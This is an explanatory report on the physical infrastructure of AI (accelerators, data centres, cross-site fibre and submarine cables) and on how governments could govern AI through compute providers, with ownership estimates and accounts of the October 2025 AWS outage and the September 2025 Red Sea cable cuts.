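# Data centres, fibre networks and cloud billing as means of holding AI to account through law and contract

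## What an AI system physically runs on

AI infrastructure consists of the chips that do the arithmetic, the data centres that house the chips, the optical fibre that joins data centres to each other and to users, and the cloud accounts through which most customers pay. "Compute" means the computing work that goes into training or running an AI system, or the capacity to do that work. Compute governance means using AI infrastructure, and the firms that run it, to observe or restrict what people do with AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives early examples from the United States. In October 2022 the government barred sales of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organisations. A year later President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to notify the government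 of any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

### Chips, servers and clusters

The basic part is the accelerator, a chip designed for the arithmetic that AI needs. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). An accelerator has many small cores that do simple sums on whole arrays of numbers at once, which suits neural networks because most of their work is multiplying large grids of numbers. A server is a single computer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes a server in an AI data centre as containing ordinary processors, several accelerators, networking and shared storage. A cluster is a group of linked servers that can work on one job, and a data centre is the building that supplies clusters with power, cooling and connections. An Nvidia server with eight H100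 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling.

FLOP and FLOP/s are often confused. FLOP counts the arithmetic operations done, while FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip does them, much like distance and speed. Nvidia's B300, a current accelerator, has a peak speed of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, so an hour at that speed would yield about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Real jobs get much less because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. The share of peak speed that a job achieves is its utilisation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilisation of 21% for steady training on B300s, or 18% including the slow warm-up after each restart.

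Executive Order 14110 used both measures, setting thresholds of 10²⁶ total operations for a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. A cluster exactly at its threshold would take about twelve days to reach the model threshold at peak speed, or about eight weeks at 21% utilisation. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed fleet into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed.

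### One request

When someone types a question into a chatbot app on a phone, the phone sends the text by radio to a mast or a home router. The text then travels over fibre to a data centre, possibly in another country. Software splits the text into tokens, short pieces that are often parts of words.

*Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) describes the path a request takes inside the cluster. Admission control lets the request in or holds it back. A router then sends it to a serving instance, which is one running copy of the model, and may choose one that has already processed the start of the same conversation. In the "prefill" phase, the instance reads the whole prompt at once, at a rate limited by arithmetic speed, and stores its intermediate results in a cache. In the "decode" phase, it produces the answer one token at a time, using the cache at every step, and memory speed is the limit.

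The user always shares the accelerator with other people. Serving systems use continuous batching, which *Large-Scale LLM Inference with Heterogeneous Workloads* (2026) explains as a repeated short cycle in which a GPU adds one token to each of many people's answers. A large model may also need more than one chip. *Load Balancing with Evolving Workloads in Large-Scale Language Model Serving* (2026) cites a set-up for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 in which 80 groups of four GPUs handle requests, while the model's components are spread across all 320. The finished tokens travel back over fibre and appear on the phone.

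*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) is a public record of 6.12 billion requests, covering a year of traffic on one commercial platform. Its totals give an average of about 5,850 input tokens and 410 output tokens per request. Requests took from less than a second to tens of seconds, and most of that time was spent on decode, the stage that generates the output. The platform logged each request's user, model, serving instance, start and finish times, and token counts. The published fields do not include the text itself.

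Customers also pay by the token. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) gives the peak list price of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model as $1.32 per million input tokens and $3.96 per million output tokens. At those rates, the average request above costs just under one US cent, or about a fifth of a cent if the whole prompt is already in the cache. The same paper prices GPU time at $2.00 an hour, close to this year's median on-demand price for the chip it used, so an hour of one accelerator costs about as much as 210 such requests. A company that builds its own product on the model sees the charge per token, though someone with a monthly chatbot subscription never does. The model's developer often pays a cloud operator in turn by the accelerator-hour, which is one accelerator at a customer's disposal for one hour.

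### One training run

Training builds the model, and inference runs it afterwards, as in the request above. Most developers keep their training runs private. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announces an exception, a run that the public can follow live. The model has 535 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and 23 billion of them are active for any one token. The plan was to train it on 18 trillion tokens between early September and 1 December 2026.

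In a run like this, engineers first put the training data on storage close to the cluster. Each accelerator takes a share of the work. The model predicts tokens, software measures how wrong the predictions were, and the accelerators exchange corrections to the parameters before they start the next step together. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses a common rule for the total: six operations per active parameter per token. For the Marin run that gives

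6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

On B300s at 21% utilisation this would take about 1.5 million accelerator-hours, or nearly 700 chips for 90 days.

When chips work in lockstep, an interruption to one stops them all. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that training a model with more than 100 billion parameters takes hundreds of GPUs working this way for weeks, and that interruptions and restarts are normal. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s over 54 days, it had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Automated recovery still kept more than 90% of the time productive.

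*EngGPT2* (2026) describes a smaller training run, which used up to 512 GPUs for about 23 days of main training, followed by shorter stages. The paper reports roughly 250,000 GPU-hours and 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, and puts the cost at €500,000, assuming €2 per GPU-hour. These totals imply about 63 trillion FLOP/s from each chip. At the run's 21% utilisation, that means a peak near 300 trillion FLOP/s, which is about right for the chips used, Nvidia's older A100s. An outsider who knows the chip type, the GPU-hours and a plausible utilisation can estimate a run's total compute in the same way.

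The largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. That is some 200 times the Marin run. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). Training times for leading language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects that growth to stop at around nine months, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods to overtake a run that started too early.

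A single request therefore takes far less computation than a training run. Of the six operations in the rule of six, two are usually attributed to running the model forwards and four to working out the corrections, and inference needs only the first two. The average request from the Nixon trace, put to a model with Marin's 23 billion active parameters, would use about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, roughly a ten-billionth of the training run. But there are billions of requests, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about equally between inference and research and training combined.

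Training and inference both need connected chips, but training depends more on the connections. Many separate groups of accelerators can serve users, each running its own copy of the model, while a large training run needs one cluster whose parts exchange data constantly. In *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*, Shilov (2026) reports that the biggest clusters are outgrowing single sites, so Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join sites in different regions. An inference cluster also has to exchange data with its users over the internet all the time, whereas a training cluster mostly reads data stored on site. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) suggest that an operator could use this difference to tell the two apart.

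### Owners, operators, developers and users

An AI system often depends on several companies, though people commonly speak of "OpenAI's data centres" or "Google's chips" as if there were only one. The owner of the building holds the land, the power connection and the cooling plant, and may be only a landlord. The owner of the chips may rent space in someone else's building. The cloud operator runs the machines, opens and closes customers' accounts and sends the bills. The AI developer trains the model and decides how to offer it. The end user types a question, often into another company's product, and that company pays the developer for access.

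OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, among others. Google owns data centres and chips, sells cloud services and develops the Gemini models. It also rents capacity from SpaceX. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user, although SpaceXAI develops models that compete with Anthropic's.

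The seller may not be the developer either. Anthropic took 48% of its revenue through cloud partners, according to Latent Space's *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks*, a newsletter on the company's share filing. An operator may also run models it had no part in making. Of the 9,174 models in the Nixon trace, 5,252 were private models that individual customers had deployed for restricted use.

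A compute provider is any company that runs accelerators for customers or for its own AI teams. The largest, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Newer firms that mainly rent out accelerators, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds. A provider's control over the machine depends on the service. It usually divides servers into virtual machines and manages them through its own software. It can also give the customer a "bare metal" server, where the customer controls all the software but the provider still controls the network.

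### The argument for governing AI through its infrastructure

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, made the fullest case for treating compute as a point of control. They note that the compute used for notable models had grown by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, that models improve fairly predictably as developers use more of it, and that wide deployment also takes a lot. If they are right, a government that can see and limit large amounts of compute has some control over the most capable AI systems and the most widely used ones.

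Four further premises concern feasibility. The first is that leading AI clusters can be detected. Each has tens of thousands of chips, draws as much power as a town and sits in a building the size of several football fields, and someone had to obtain permits and a grid connection for it.

Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip doing one customer's work cannot do another's at the same time. Data and algorithms are different because anyone with a copy can make more. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failure in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

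An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections, but has no comparable way to measure the skill of a research team.

The supply chain is concentrated. In 2024 one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, and a few large companies dominated cloud computing. A rule that binds a few firms can therefore affect most of the industry.

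Sastry and colleagues rated the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same properties:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

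The last row bears on the alternative of leaving development alone and regulating harmful uses. Sastry and colleagues expect such regulation too, but doubt that it would be enough for the gravest risks. People can copy or steal a finished model and run it on relatively few chips, where regulators would struggle to find it. Its effects may also spread well beyond the place where it runs, for example if someone uses it to design a pathogen. Control over compute would let governments act earlier by monitoring who is building what, steering capacity towards some projects and away from others, and enforcing rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that policy proposals increasingly treat compute as a means of governing AI for these reasons, and examines their assumptions about the technology.

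*Governing Through the Cloud* applies the argument to compute providers. Heim and colleagues compare these companies to banks, which check customers' identities and keep records to prevent money laundering, and to airlines, which must refuse boarding to some passengers. They propose four roles for compute providers.

As securers, providers would protect models and data from theft, with guards and locks at the site and firewalls and up-to-date firmware on the machines. As record keepers, they would keep information such as who rented which hardware and for how long, most of which they already collect for billing and maintenance, so that investigators could trace a system to its developer after an accident. As verifiers, they would actively check who the customer is and whether its jobs match what it has declared. As enforcers, they would slow or stop a customer's job, or close its account,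 when the customer breaks the law or the terms of service.

Heim and colleagues illustrate how the roles work together with a rule that developers must notify the government before any training run above a set amount of compute. Suppose a customer declares that it will train several small models, which need no notice. The provider compares the declaration with the customer's usage and flags a mismatch for investigation. If the customer declares a large run, the provider could withhold the chips until the customer proves that it has notified the government. The provider would keep much of the information it holds from the state unless a law or a warrant required its release. The duties would also cover companies that run their own models on their own chips, so a developer could not escape them by calling its usage internal.

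## Who owns the data centres, and what happens when one fails

Placing duties on compute providers makes most sense if a few companies hold most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world total, and Meta about a tenth.

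Nobody keeps a public register of who owns AI chips, so these shares are estimates. According to its *Methodology* (2026), Epoch AI works out who owns Nvidia chips from Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. It assigns all Google TPUs to Google, all Amazon Trainium accelerators to Amazon, and Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a single group. The TPU rule will need revising because the chip company Broadcom plans to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic.

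The data cover chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, but miss some owners. If the missing chips belong mostly to smaller companies, 71% is too high. Epoch AI also converts every chip to H100-equivalents by its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format, but peak speed can differ from how useful a chip is in practice. The series starts in 2024 because coverage of earlier years is weaker, so it is unclear whether the rise of eight percentage points is part of a longer trend.

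### Ownership and use

The picture changes when one asks who uses the chips. Epoch AI gives these estimates for the five developers with the most compute in December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
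| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI chips sold by that date at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents and concludes that the five developers probably used less than half of the compute in operation. The exact share depends on the delay between a chip's sale and its first use. If the delay is three months, about 16 million were running and the five used 38% of them. If it is six months, about 12 million were running and the share rises to 51%. The shorter delay looks more likely for cloud companies. CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and of weeks by the end of that year. But chip sellers sometimes book a sale before the cloud company has the hardware, which lengthens the delay.

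Ownership and use differ partly because the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic rent is counted in their cloud providers' shares. The owners also use their chips for other work. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies using Gemini. DeepMind shares the other half with products such as recommender systems, which choose what people see next. Meta uses many of its accelerators to pick posts and advertisements, and by outside estimates from mid-2025, this used about as much compute as its most advanced AI models. Other users of compute include smaller language-model companies, firms that run freely downloadable models, and developers of image, biology and robotics systems.

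Some compute is hard to assign to a single company. When a customer buys access to an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft runs the model on its own machines and OpenAI takes part of the revenue without controlling the hardware. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of OpenAI's total. Including it might raise the total by about 25%, and at most 50%.

A regulator can use the ownership share to estimate how much hardware a rule could reach through five companies, much of it unrelated to advanced language models. The use share indicates how much compute a rule would miss if it applied only to the best-known developers. On these figures, it would miss half or more, which is enough to train many large models.

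The two measures may converge. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing a third faster than the world. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. The example is only illustrative, since chip factories and investors would have to keep pace.

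### The largest sites

Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres. It defines a data centre as one or more buildings, usually less than 10 kilometres apart, with a common operator or hardware owner. As of early December 2026, the five largest by compute are all in the United States. In the table, "IT power" is the electricity the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling.

| Site | Chip owner | Users | H100-equivalents | IT power |
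|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

Prometheus is the only one of the five sites where the owner is the sole user. Anthropic uses two of the other sites and OpenAI uses the remaining two, and neither company owns the chips at any of them. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, is the third user of Colossus 2.

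A data centre's power capacity is a poor guide to its compute. New Carlisle can draw about a quarter more electricity than Abilene but has a fifth less compute because the sites use different chips. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) lists Amazon's Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle, while Abilene has newer Nvidia models. An inspector who knew only the size of each site's grid connection would wrongly conclude that New Carlisle had more compute.

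The estimates, which rest on satellite images, permits and company documents, are also rough. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the true IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate about 80% of the time. The estimates therefore can't establish whether Prometheus or Fairwater Atlanta has more capacity. Epoch AI's log of changes, *AI data centers updates* (2026), records two large revisions. On 27 November, the group raised its figure for Colossus 2 by a third, from 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, to correct the estimate. Three days later, it raised its figure for Prometheus by more than 40% because Meta had brought more capacity into operation.

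The list is also incomplete. Epoch concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will reach about 100 megawatts, with a lower threshold outside the United States. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that its 86 sites held 44% of global AI compute in September 2026. That leaves more than half at sites Epoch had not mapped, perhaps much of it in smaller or older buildings.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

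China's largest sites are much smaller. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's biggest. They estimated the power of its buildings from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and left out one of the campus's three zones because it had too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. Signs such as moving fans and water vapour suggested that three of the four remaining buildings were in use.

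To estimate compute from power, Cottier and Bye needed to know which chips were inside the buildings, which satellite images cannot show. They assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling about four months earlier. This gave an estimate of about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That was 7% of the figure for Colossus 2 at the time. It is about 5.5% of the Colossus 2 figure as corrected on 27 November, and the top of the interval is just under 10%.

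Horinger has 170 megawatts of IT power, about a seventh of Colossus 2's, but only an eighteenth of its compute. Each megawatt supports around 480 H100-equivalents at Horinger and nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag in chip performance and efficiency to US export controls. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, when another building should open with Huawei's next generation of chips.

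Comparing these two sites supports only the conclusion that China has nothing close to the largest American clusters in a single place, which matters most for large training runs. It does not measure either country's total computing capacity. A Chinese developer could combine several campuses, and VNET's Bayin Ulanqab site, also in Inner Mongolia, has about 108,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's latest estimate.

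### Which countries host accelerators

Most countries have no data centre like Colossus or Horinger. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins examined where customers could rent AI chips from large public clouds. They checked the websites and customer interfaces of three American providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) as they stood in October 2023. For each cloud region (a group of linked data centres in one area), they recorded which of five Nvidia accelerators it offered. They also interviewed ten people from government, research and the cloud companies.

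The six providers had 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions, in 30 countries, offered at least one of the accelerators. China had 27 of the 101 and the United States had 22, which together was almost as many as the rest of the world. The American regions had better chips. Eight of them offered the H100, which was Nvidia's newest at the time, and the only other region that did was in the Netherlands.

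Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted countries into three groups. The "Compute North" is the 17 countries, including the United States and China, that have chips suited to training (the A100 or H100). The "Compute South" is the 13 countries that have only the V100, a 2017 chip that was still adequate for inference. Every other country is in the "Compute Desert", where these providers have no such accelerators. The desert includes all low-income countries and some rich ones.

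ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a later count, which found accelerators in 132 of 225 cloud regions, in 33 countries. Of those countries, 24 had infrastructure for training. The rise from 17 may reflect new investment, but the later count also included other providers, such as OVHcloud in Europe, so the two totals are not strictly comparable.

The original census counted places and types of chip but could not count the chips themselves, whose numbers the cloud companies treat as highly confidential. A region with a few dozen H100s therefore scored the same as one with tens of thousands. The census also left out Google's TPUs and all private clusters. The United Arab Emirates shows how much these gaps can matter. In 2023 the country had three cloud regions but none of the listed accelerators, so the census classed it as a compute desert. On 1 December 2026 Epoch AI marked the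 Stargate site there as operational, with 253,000 H100-equivalents, about three times as many as Horinger.

A state has territorial jurisdiction over the data centres it hosts. This is the easiest kind of jurisdiction to enforce, because officials can visit the building and bring its operator before a local court. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that a country in the Compute North could require an audit of a developer's data and algorithms before training begins. A country in the Compute South could set conditions on which systems run locally, but would have little influence over how developers build them.

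A host that imposes strict conditions on training may lose the work, because developers can take it elsewhere. People interviewed for the census said that a developer can usually send a training job to an American region with little loss of performance, since nobody is waiting for an immediate reply. Inference is harder to move, because distance slows the answers and transferring data costs money.

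The operator's nationality limits the host's power too. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. It gives an initial estimate that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value, which it uses as a stand-in for compute. Those companies must obey American law as well as local law. The US Cloud Act of 2018, for example, lets American investigators seek data that a US company holds in any country. So the United States may be able to regulate chips that have already left its territory, while a country that has paid for a local data centre may find that its operator is subject to two governments' laws. Ownership and use are divided at the Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, where Epoch AI lists G42, an Abu Dhabi company, as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user.

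### The October 2025 outage

Because data centres are concentrated among a few owners and in a few locations, one failure can also affect many services at once. A clear recent example is the outage in Amazon's Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025) describes the outage and gives all times in Pacific time.

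The fault began in the software that maintains addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many of Amazon's other services depend. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which turns names into network addresses. The machines behind the name change constantly, so one program draws up lists of their current addresses, and three copies of a second program, each in a different part of the region, apply the lists to DNS.

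That night one copy ran unusually slowly. A second copy installed a much newer list and started deleting old ones. The slow copy then overwrote the new list with its outdated one, which the second copy's clean-up deleted. At 11:48 pm the directory had no addresses for DynamoDB in the region. The automation could not repair the records after the deletion, so engineers had to fix them by hand. They identified the problem at 12:38 am and restored the addresses at 2:25 am. Customers could connect again by 2:40 am, as their stored copies of the empty entry expired.

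By then the outage had also affected EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. EC2's management software holds a lease on each physical server and renews it through regular checks that rely on DynamoDB. Leases lapsed during the outage, and a server without one cannot accept new virtual machines. When DynamoDB recovered, the software tried to renew so many leases at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Engineers began limiting the incoming work and restarting parts of the system at 4:14 am, and had restored the leases by 5:28 am.

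New virtual machines could now start, but a backlog delayed their network settings, which left many unable to communicate. This caused a third failure, in the load balancers, which spread traffic over several machines and test whether each one is healthy. They tested new machines before the network settings arrived, marked them as faulty and withdrew capacity, then restored it when a later test succeeded. Engineers switched off the automatic withdrawal at 9:36 am. EC2 was fully back at 1:50 pm and the load balancers at 2:09 pm, more than fourteen hours after the first fault. Some customers of Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, waited until early on 21 October for service to recover.

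Machines that were already running before the outage kept working. But many applications start new machines throughout the day or keep their records in DynamoDB. Amazon's services for running short programs, operating call centres and signing in to accounts also partly failed. Reuters reported that the AI search company Perplexity, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the trading app Robinhood attributed their outages to Amazon.

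### One building, one region, one company, one control system

The power, cooling and chips in Northern Virginia kept working throughout the outage. Amazon divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres with separate power and networks, so that a fire or flood in one leaves the others running. Customers who had copied their applications into every zone still lost access to DynamoDB, because all the zones relied on the same directory entry.

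Relying on a single data centre is a greater problem for training than for inference. When one site fails, a company with copies of its model at several sites can send users' requests to the others if they have spare capacity. If a cluster such as Abilene fails, a training run there has to stop. It can resume elsewhere only if the developer has saved its progress off site and can find one of the few other clusters of similar size.

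A second region protects against most regional failures but requires duplicate machines and data, and the customer still depends on the same company. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Amazon's Project Rainier, which had a million Trainium2 chips running Claude by late October 2025, is spread over three states. A storm in Indiana would not disable all of it, but a bankruptcy, a contract dispute or a deliberate cut-off could affect every site at once. Anthropic reduces that risk by also renting from Google and SpaceXAI. Moving a workload between providers is still laborious, because software written for Trainium does not run unchanged on TPUs or Nvidia chips.

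A fault can spread between regions that share no buildings if they share control systems. During the October outage, some Redshift customers in every Amazon region could not log in for about an hour and a half because the service checked their identities through Northern Virginia. Amazon afterwards disabled the faulty DNS automation worldwide until it could correct the fault.

Google had a wider failure of this kind on 12 June 2025. According to its incident report, the software that checks whether a request to Google Cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota received a policy with blank fields. Google copies such policies worldwide within seconds, so the blank fields crashed the software in region after region. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and most regions recovered within a few hours, but a large region in the central United States took longer because restarting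 programs overloaded their shared database. Customers who had spread their machines across continents to guard against local disasters were still exposed, because every machine depended on the same check.

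## The fibre routes between chips, data centres and users

An AI system's data travels over three kinds of network: the links between chips in a cluster, the fibre between data centres, and the long-distance cables that reach users. These networks carry very different amounts of data, and a government could learn or restrict very different things by controlling each one. Engineers measure network speed in bits per second. A byte is eight bits, a gigabit (Gbit) is a billion bits, and a terabit (Tbit) is a trillion bits.

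### Links inside a cluster

Accelerators working on one job constantly exchange partial results and corrections. "Scale-up" links join the accelerators in a rack so closely that they behave almost like one large chip, and "scale-out" links join the racks to each other. Microsoft's Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta use both kinds of link. The trade site TechInformed reports that they use Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, which hold 72 GPUs each. Converge Digest's *Microsoft details network silicon and data center architecture* reports that the Ethernet connections between GPUs run at 800 Gbit/s.

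This network stays within the site, and the compute provider normally owns and runs it. If a link breaks during training, the accelerators that depend on it fall behind and the others have to wait. Designers therefore add spare paths. Lockwood, who has published technical notes on Fairwater, says Microsoft chose a protocol that supports packet spraying, in which the sender spreads the pieces of a message over many paths at once. Losing one path then slows the message but need not stop it. A break matters less for inference, because the router can send requests to another copy of the model.

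### Private fibre between sites

Developers who want to train one model at two sites have to move some of this traffic over much longer distances. Suppose that each site holds a full copy of a model with a trillion parameters and trains it on different data. After every step the sites must combine their corrections, one number per parameter. At two bytes per number, a single exchange comes to

10¹² × 2 × 8 = 16 trillion bits.

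How long this takes depends on the link. The last column below assumes ten seconds of computing per step, with the chips idle during the exchange.

| Link speed | Time for one exchange | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 160 seconds | 6% |
| 800 Gbit/s | 20 seconds | 33% |
| 1.6 Tbit/s | 10 seconds | 50% |
| 10 Tbit/s | 1.6 seconds | 86% |

Real systems do somewhat better than this, because software can compress the corrections or send them while the chips keep computing. If sending and computing overlapped perfectly, 1.6 Tbit/s would be just enough in this example. At 100 Gbit/s, the chips would still be idle more than 90% of the time. Inside a cluster, the same exchange is easy because many links share it. A thousand GPUs that each sent a thousandth of the data at 800 Gbit/s would finish in 0.02 seconds.

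Distance also adds a delay that more bandwidth can't remove. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal needs at least 5.6 milliseconds to cover the roughly 700 miles between Fairwater's two sites. This delay hardly matters if the sites exchange data once per training step, but it would matter a great deal if the developer split individual layers of the model between them, because the chips would then have to wait for each other many times within each step. Tightly synchronised training across sites therefore needs exceptional links and a careful division of the work, although methods that exchange corrections less often can work with far less.

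Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the AI WAN (wide area network), a dedicated optical network the company has built to connect its AI sites. Microsoft added more than 120,000 fibre miles across the United States in a year. A fibre mile is a mile of one strand, and a cable holds many strands, so the cable itself is much shorter. The total would be enough for about 170 strands along the whole route from Wisconsin to Atlanta. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"*, some of the fibre is new and some came with earlier acquisitions.

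Microsoft's Atlanta site opened in October 2025 and connects directly to its Wisconsin site. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* describes the pair as an experiment in running two huge campuses as one supercomputer. Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft general manager, said in the company's announcement that "it's running one complex job across millions of pieces of hardware". The network serves OpenAI, Microsoft's AI Superintelligence Team and its Copilot assistant. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Microsoft promises that data will cross the fibre without congestion.

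These accounts are good evidence that a hyperscaler has paid for cross-site training and intends to use it, but weaker evidence of how well it works. No public figure appears to exist for the bandwidth between the two sites, or for the utilisation of a training run spread over both.

If someone cut the fibre between two data centres, a training run using both would have to pause or continue at one of them with fewer chips. Both could still answer users over other routes. The company that owns the chips also controls the private network between the sites, so an outside investigator would probably have to ask that company what the link carries.

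Cross-site training also complicates any rule that measures one site at a time. Executive Order 14110 applied its cluster threshold to machines in a single data centre connected at more than 100 Gbit/s. A developer with two sites just under the threshold, joined by fast fibre, would not have had to report either cluster, although the order's separate threshold for models could still have applied.

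### Cables to users

Answering users in text takes remarkably little bandwidth. If a million people each receive 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the total is

1,000,000 × 50 × 4 × 8 = 1.6 Gbit/s.

That is less than a six-thousandth of the 10 Tbit/s link in the table. Addresses, encryption and other packaging around each token add to the traffic, but even a fiftyfold increase would bring it only to 80 Gbit/s. Prompts are larger than answers but still small. Requests in the year-long trace that Nixon and colleagues published average about 25 kilobytes of text, input and output combined. Spread evenly over the year, this text would come to about 39 Mbit/s, which many home broadband connections could carry. Images, audio and video need much more bandwidth.

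For comparison, the research firm TeleGeography estimated that the world had 1,835 Tbit/s of international internet bandwidth in 2025, a figure cited in *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026), a draft order by the US telecoms regulator, the FCC. The million users above would use less than a millionth of it. A company that serves text to users abroad therefore needs reliable routes, but they don't need to be especially large. If every route fails, the users lose the service even though the chips are still running.

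Most of these international routes run under the sea. A submarine cable comes ashore at a landing point, where the owner connects it to networks on land. Submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE), which may be in a data centre further inland, turns the optical signals in the cable into traffic that those networks can carry. The cable's owner can lease capacity or sell an "indefeasible right of use", a long-term right to use part of the cable. The owner of the cable, the owner of the terminal equipment and the company whose traffic passes through may therefore be three different firms.

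Telecoms companies own many cables, often jointly, and technology companies now own some too. 凤凰网's *美国又对海底光缆下黑手* (2026), a Chinese article hostile to American cable policy, lists Google and Meta among the companies likely to benefit from faster approvals for new cables. It also reports that four manufacturers, from the United States, Japan, France and China, have made and laid about 98% of the world's submarine cables. A cloud company that owns a cable controls more of the path between its data centres and its users, but the cable still runs through the same straits and stretches of seabed as other companies' cables.

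### The Red Sea cuts of September 2025

Fifteen submarine cables pass through the Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, according to AP's *Commercial shipping likely cut Red Sea cables that disrupted internet access*. On 6 September 2025 four cables in the Red Sea failed: SEA-ME-WE-4, IMEWE, FALCON GCX and Europe India Gateway. Gambrell (2025), in *Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet in Asia, Middle East*, reported that Yemen's Houthi movement, which had been attacking ships in the area, denied involvement. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, thought a merchant ship had probably dragged its anchor across the cables. The monitoring company ThousandEyes attributes roughly 30% of cable faults worldwide each year to dragged anchors.

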